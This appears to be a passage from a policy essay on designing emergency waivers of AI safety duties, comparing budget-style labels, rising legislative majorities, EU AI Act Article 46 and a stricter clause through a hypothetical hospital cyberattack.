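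Two bodies that answer to the same minister may still do what the minister wants. Deeks and Eichensehr argue in *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* that disagreement within government can produce better policy, and that emergency powers now let presidents avoid it. But dividing a decision between two bodies slows it down. In a cyberattack, a day of disagreement could lead to deaths, so an AI law would need deadlines measured in hours and enough staff on duty to meet them.

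### What a waiver can never cover

A law could forbid waiving safety duties that take little time and prevent the worst harm, such as keeping a way to switch the system off, recording what it does and reporting serious incidents. It could also forbid publishing the weights of a dangerous model in any circumstances. These limits would stop an exception for one slow test from becoming an exemption from every duty. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons already has a similar limit, since its emergency waiver does not cover the legal review.

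An agency could keep a protected duty in name while reducing what the duty requires. Ackerman's proposal for emergency detention includes an absolute ban on torture. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, the law professors Tribe and Gudridge (2004) ask how a judge would decide whether sleep deprivation counts as torture if the ban came without the body of law that explains it. Similarly, a duty of "human oversight" could come to mean only that one exhausted employee clicks "approve". A measurable minimum, such as a requirement that staff can stop the system within a minute, would be harder to evade.

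#### Named systems and uses

Each waiver should name the system, the user and the purpose. That would keep unrelated products from benefiting from the same crisis, the way Alaskan fisheries benefited from the Hurricane Sandy bill. The FDA could quickly end its authorization of two malaria drugs partly because they had failed and partly because little else depended on the authorization.

A developer could get around this limit by updating a system until it was effectively a different product with the same name. Tying the waiver to a specific version would prevent that, though the regulator would then need a quick way to approve security fixes.

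Tribe and Gudridge criticise Ackerman for leaving the government's emergency powers unclear. They point out that powers listed in law beforehand may not suit the crisis, but that a legislature choosing them after an attack does so when it is least able to give liberty its proper weight. AI waivers allow a compromise in which the legislature decides beforehand which duties officials may lift, and officials choose which AI system the waiver covers when the crisis comes.

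### Expiry dates

A short sunset is meant to keep an emergency declaration from outlasting a real emergency. Sunsets have a poor record when the person who wants the declaration to continue can also renew it, as American presidents do with national emergencies each year.

Several American bills would make a president's emergency declaration expire unless Congress approved it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would set the limit at 30 days, and the Protecting Our Democracy Act, which passed the House in December 2021, would have set it at 20. The president would need a majority of both chambers to continue an emergency, whereas opponents now need two-thirds of both to end one.

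However, the ARTICLE ONE Act's 30-day limit would not apply to emergencies under the main sanctions law, which, as the Cato Institute explains, account for more than 90 per cent of modern declarations. The argument for this exemption is that Congress would otherwise have to hold many hurried votes on uncontroversial sanctions. Andrew Boyle of the Brennan Center has proposed a 90-day limit for new sanctions emergencies, followed by one vote a year on all continuing programmes. Members could propose removing individual programmes from the package but could not add anything else.

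AI waivers could raise the same problem, because a legislature could not vote separately on hundreds of systems. It could vote on whether the crisis continued, and if it voted that the crisis was over, every waiver that depended on the crisis would end. If it voted on waivers as a package, Boyle's rule on amendments would help keep a weak waiver from surviving because it was grouped with strong ones.

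A limit that nobody can extend can also cause problems, because it may run out while the danger continues. Poland's constitution, as Ackerman describes it, lets the president declare an emergency for up to 90 days, with a single 60-day extension if parliament agrees. Ackerman thinks officials are tempted to break the law when it ends a state of emergency before the danger has passed. A hospital still under attack when its last permitted waiver of AI safety requirements ran out would face the same temptation.

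### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman proposes letting emergencies continue but making each renewal harder. He designed the scheme after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for governments that might need to detain suspects without the usual evidence.

| Stage | Approval needed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The executive alone | One week if the legislature is sitting, otherwise up to two |
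| First vote | A majority | Two or three months |
| Second vote | 60 per cent | Two months |
| Third vote | 70 per cent | Two months |
| Later votes | 80 per cent | Two months each |

After about six or seven months, 21 opponents in a chamber of 100 could end the emergency. Ackerman expects the rising threshold to affect behaviour well before then. A government that knows it will need opposition votes has a reason to use its powers sparingly, and it can't easily campaign as the country's only protector if the opposition has also voted to extend the emergency. Legislators who voted for the emergency can later vote to end it without looking weak.

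Ackerman's rule also stops a government that fails to win 80 per cent from letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day with a simple majority. The threshold for a new emergency starts at the level the old one had reached and falls by one step every two months.

The scheme is meant to prevent the sort of drift seen in American war spending, which Congress approved year after year without the votes getting harder to win.

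#### Would the votes restrain anyone?

Ackerman himself raises the possibility that an elaborate emergency procedure would encourage governments to use it. Tribe and Gudridge think he never resolves this problem. They imagine an attack on a shopping mall that kills a dozen people, and ask how politicians could tell the victims' families that the attack wasn't serious enough to be an emergency.

Tribe and Gudridge also doubt that repeated votes would produce moderation. Research on group decisions suggests that people who largely agree can become more extreme as they deliberate, and that doubters may keep quiet as the majority grows. If legislators behave this way, a government might win 80 per cent support more easily than Ackerman expects. Tribe and Gudridge accept that legislators may be less prone to these effects than other people.

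Emergency powers may also be the wrong tool. Tribe and Gudridge argue that preventing terrorism depends more on patient work, such as translating and sharing information, than on sweeping powers that last a few months. They call Ackerman's scheme "broad where it needs to be narrow" and think its powers would end too soon for ongoing work. Similarly, a permanent team able to test an AI system in two days might do more good than a power to skip a test that takes a month.

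Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his solution. Politicians who exploit panic do seem unlikely to adopt strict limits on themselves, or to keep them. The US Senate, for example, let its 60-vote rule on emergency labels lapse for seven months.

High thresholds can also be dangerous in a real crisis, because a small minority could end an emergency exception that most legislators thought necessary, or demand favours in return for continuing it.

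#### A two-thirds vote on spending

The Budgeting for Disasters Act would apply a simpler version of the idea to the US budget. According to the Cato Institute's *Proposals to Reform the Emergency Spending Process* (2024), the bill would raise the vote needed to keep a disputed emergency label in the Senate from three-fifths (60 votes) to two-thirds (67 votes). The Cato Institute argues that a real crisis would easily attract enough support, citing the declaration of war after the attack on Pearl Harbor, which passed 82 to 0 in the Senate and 388 to 1 in the House.

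Few emergencies are as clear as Pearl Harbor. The higher threshold would also matter only if a senator objected, which was unlikely for the 2023 side deal because both parties wanted its emergency labels. It could make some bills worse if their supporters won the seven extra votes by adding seven more local projects.

#### South Africa's other route

South Africa's constitution has for years required a larger vote to extend a state of emergency more than once. The text on Acts Online limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which it can do for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and each later one needs 60 per cent.

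When covid arrived, the South African government used a different law. It lets a minister declare a national state of disaster for three months, then extend it by a month at a time without a vote in parliament. The minister declared one on 15 March 2020, and the government's *Extension of a National State of Disaster (COVID-19)* (2021) extended it to 15 March 2022, for a total of two years.

The Democratic Alliance, an opposition party, argued that the law allowed what amounted to a state of emergency without the constitutional safeguards. In 2024 a majority of the appeal court disagreed, pointing out that a state of emergency lets the government suspend many rights, while in a state of disaster people can still challenge every restriction in court. The court also read the law as allowing an extension only when the facts made it necessary.

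The government may have had good reasons for its choice, because the constitution allows a state of emergency only when the life of the nation is threatened and action is needed to restore peace and order. But the safeguards had no effect in the country's largest recent crisis. A review of Ackerman's later book in The New York Review of Books similarly objected that his plan would not stop officials from using other legal powers.

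An AI law could therefore state that no general emergency power may suspend its safety duties. Elena Chachko, who co-wrote *Emergency Powers for Good*, proposes a rule that would help if the legislature left this out. In Notice & Comment's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, she argues that when a government uses a broad emergency law in a new way, courts should presume that the broad law doesn't override a narrower one on the same subject. Under that rule, a specific AI exception would make it harder for a government to use a vaguer power instead.

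### Registers and courts

A public register would make it harder for waivers to become common without anyone noticing. For each one, it could list the AI system, the requirement waived, the reasons, the official responsible, the end date and the result of any later test. American budget law has no such register. Presidents must report what they spend under national emergencies, but the Cato Institute says there is no central collection of these reports and the public often can't see them. The National Emergency Expenditure Reporting Transparency Act would add future reports to an existing system for publishing data on federal spending.

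Publicity doesn't always embarrass people, however. Congress repeatedly labeled salaries as emergency spending, even though the labels appeared in public laws. Agencies can also keep entries secret or make them too vague to be useful.

Ackerman would handle information that has to stay secret by giving opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the majority would choose the one it found least objectionable. Opposition members have a motive to look for abuse, but they would also be blamed if they published something that helped an attacker.

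Courts can stop a misuse that the other safeguards have missed. Chachko finds that American judges have become more willing to question emergency powers under presidents of both parties. For example, when the Trump administration used a 1798 wartime law to deport alleged gang members, within weeks the Supreme Court required the government to give them notice and a chance to object. An American citizen the government detained after the September 11 attacks had waited three years for a comparable ruling.

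These rulings mostly concerned what the law allowed, not whether there was an emergency. South Africa's constitution lets courts review both. Under the text in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2*, any competent court may rule on a declaration of emergency, its extension, or an action that follows from the declaration.

Court review is easiest to evade when nobody affected knows about the waiver, or when the waiver ends before a judge hears the case. An AI law could give patient groups and data protection authorities the right to sue, and require a first hearing within days. Judges working that quickly might defer to the government, but they could at least check whether the regulator followed the procedure.

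### Making the claimant pay later

The Cato Institute thinks requiring Congress to offset emergency spending would probably have more effect than any other budget reform. The Emergency Spending Accountability Act would automatically cut spending by a fifth of the emergency amount in each of the next five years, so $100 billion of emergency spending would lead to cuts of $20 billion a year. The Responsible Budget Targets Act would spread the repayment over six years. Both bills draw on the Swiss debt brake and are meant to give Congress less reason to label routine costs as emergencies.

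The first bill has a flaw that an AI law should avoid. It exempts defence, veterans' programmes, Social Security and Medicare from the cuts, and requires discretionary emergency money to be offset by cuts to other discretionary accounts. Civilian programmes would therefore repay all the money for a war, and the Pentagon, which had received it, would lose nothing. Congress could also cancel the cuts with another law, as it does with PAYGO. The bill had not left committee by June 2026, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket (2025).

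The AI equivalent would be a duty to complete the skipped tests, paid for by the developer or agency that received the waiver. The developer might also have to publish the results, and the regulator could refuse it another waiver until it did. Late tests may still find a flaw before more people use the system. They also make a waiver much less useful to a company that merely wants to avoid testing.

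The duty to finish the tests would be easy to evade if the regulator kept extending the deadline, or if the developer withdrew the system and called the tests pointless. A deposit refunded only after the tests were finished would give the developer a reason not to delay.

#### Why a costly duty helps reviewers

Suppose a regulator receives 100 waiver requests, and only five concern real emergencies. Its reviewers approve 95 per cent of the emergency requests and 30 per cent of the rest. Now suppose a burdensome follow-up duty halves the number of non-emergency requests. These figures are invented, and the table shows averages.

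| | No follow-up duty | With the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests | 5 | 5 |
| False requests | 95 | 47.5 |
| Real requests approved | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| False requests approved | 28.5 | 14.25 |
| All approvals | 33.25 | 19 |
| Share of approvals that are real | 14% | 25% |

The reviewers reject most false requests, but false requests so outnumber real ones that, without the duty, about six of every seven approvals are false. The duty halves the number of false approvals without requiring anyone to judge requests better. Reviewers could get the same result by approving only 15 per cent of false requests, but in a hurry they might also reject more real ones.

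Whether a follow-up duty makes the exception worthwhile depends on how much harm each misuse does. In the earlier example of a system that users could switch off quickly, each proper use saved 180 lives on average and each misuse led to 20 deaths. On these figures, the exception saves a net 285 lives without the duty and 570 with it. In the version where users could not stop the harm in time, a proper use saved 100 lives and a misuse led to 100 deaths. The exception then results in a net loss of 2,375 lives without the duty and 950 with it. A follow-up duty therefore can't justify waivers for systems that nobody can switch off.

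The duty could also deter people with real emergencies. If it deterred one of the five, the exception for systems with an off switch would still save 399 lives, more than without the duty. If it deterred two, the exception would save only 228, fewer than without the duty. The cost should therefore deter a company that is avoiding a test, but not a hospital under attack. Refunding the deposit promptly would help.

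### One cyberattack under three sets of rules

Suppose criminals lock the patient records of a European hospital in March 2028. A company has a defensive AI model that could remove the intruders in six days, but its conformity assessment will take another 40 days. No one knows that the model sometimes mistakes heart monitors for infected computers and disconnects them. Article 46 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so this example assumes that the law classes the model as high-risk.

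The table compares three ways of handling the case. The first copies the US budget label, with a health minister and prime minister in place of Congress and the president. The third is an invented clause that combines several of the limits above. The delays are also invented, except for the 15 days that Article 46 gives other governments to object.

| Day | Budget-style label | Article 46 | Stricter clause |
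|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The minister labels the model an emergency, along with late scheduling software. The prime minister confirms both, and the hospital starts the model. | The hospital requests permission and waits. | The cyber agency certifies the attack. The developer pays a deposit, and the regulator begins a one-day trial on a copy of the network. |
| 2 | The model disconnects heart monitors on a ward. | The authority examines the developer's evidence. | The trial reveals the fault. The regulator permits use for 14 days if a technician approves each disconnection, and the hospital starts the model. |
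| 3 | Staff reconnect the monitors and keep using the model. | The examination continues. | The waiver appears in a public register, without details that would help the attackers. |
| 6 | The model is still running. | The developer has fixed the fault. The authority finds that the model complies, grants permission and informs other governments. | The model is still running. |
| 7 | The hospital recovers its records. | The model is running. | The model is still running. |
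| 8 | The exemption continues. | The model is still running. | The hospital recovers its records, and the waiver ends. |
| 12 | The exemption continues. | The hospital recovers its records. | The developer continues the assessment. |
| 21 | The exemption continues. | The time for other governments to object ends. | The developer continues the assessment. |
| 41 | Nobody has to finish the assessment. | The developer finishes the assessment. | The developer finishes the assessment, and the regulator refunds the deposit. |

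Under the budget-style label, the hospital gets its records back sooner, but patients are put at risk and the scheduling software is exempt for no good reason. Under Article 46, the fault is caught, but the hospital goes without its records for five more days. The hospital can't use the Act's urgent route, which is only for police and civil protection authorities. If a civil protection agency ran the model for the hospital, it might be able to start on day 1 and ask for permission afterwards, but nobody would have checked for the fault before it started.

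The stricter clause is faster than Article 46 because it requires a short trial instead of a finding that the model meets all the Act's requirements. This is a lower standard, and it works well here only because the trial happens to reveal the fault. A short trial could miss a rarer fault. The stricter clause could also be as slow as Article 46 if the hospital has no up-to-date copy of its network or the regulator has no staff who can run a trial overnight.

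If the attack lasted longer, a five-member panel could vote on each 14-day renewal. The first renewal, on day 16, would need three votes; the second, on day 30, would need four; and any after that, from day 44, would need all five. A developer that finished its assessment on day 41 would never need a unanimous vote, but one that delayed the work could lose its permission because a single member objected. The hospital would then lose its defence too, so the panel would need the power to make the developer hand over the unfinished tests to someone else.
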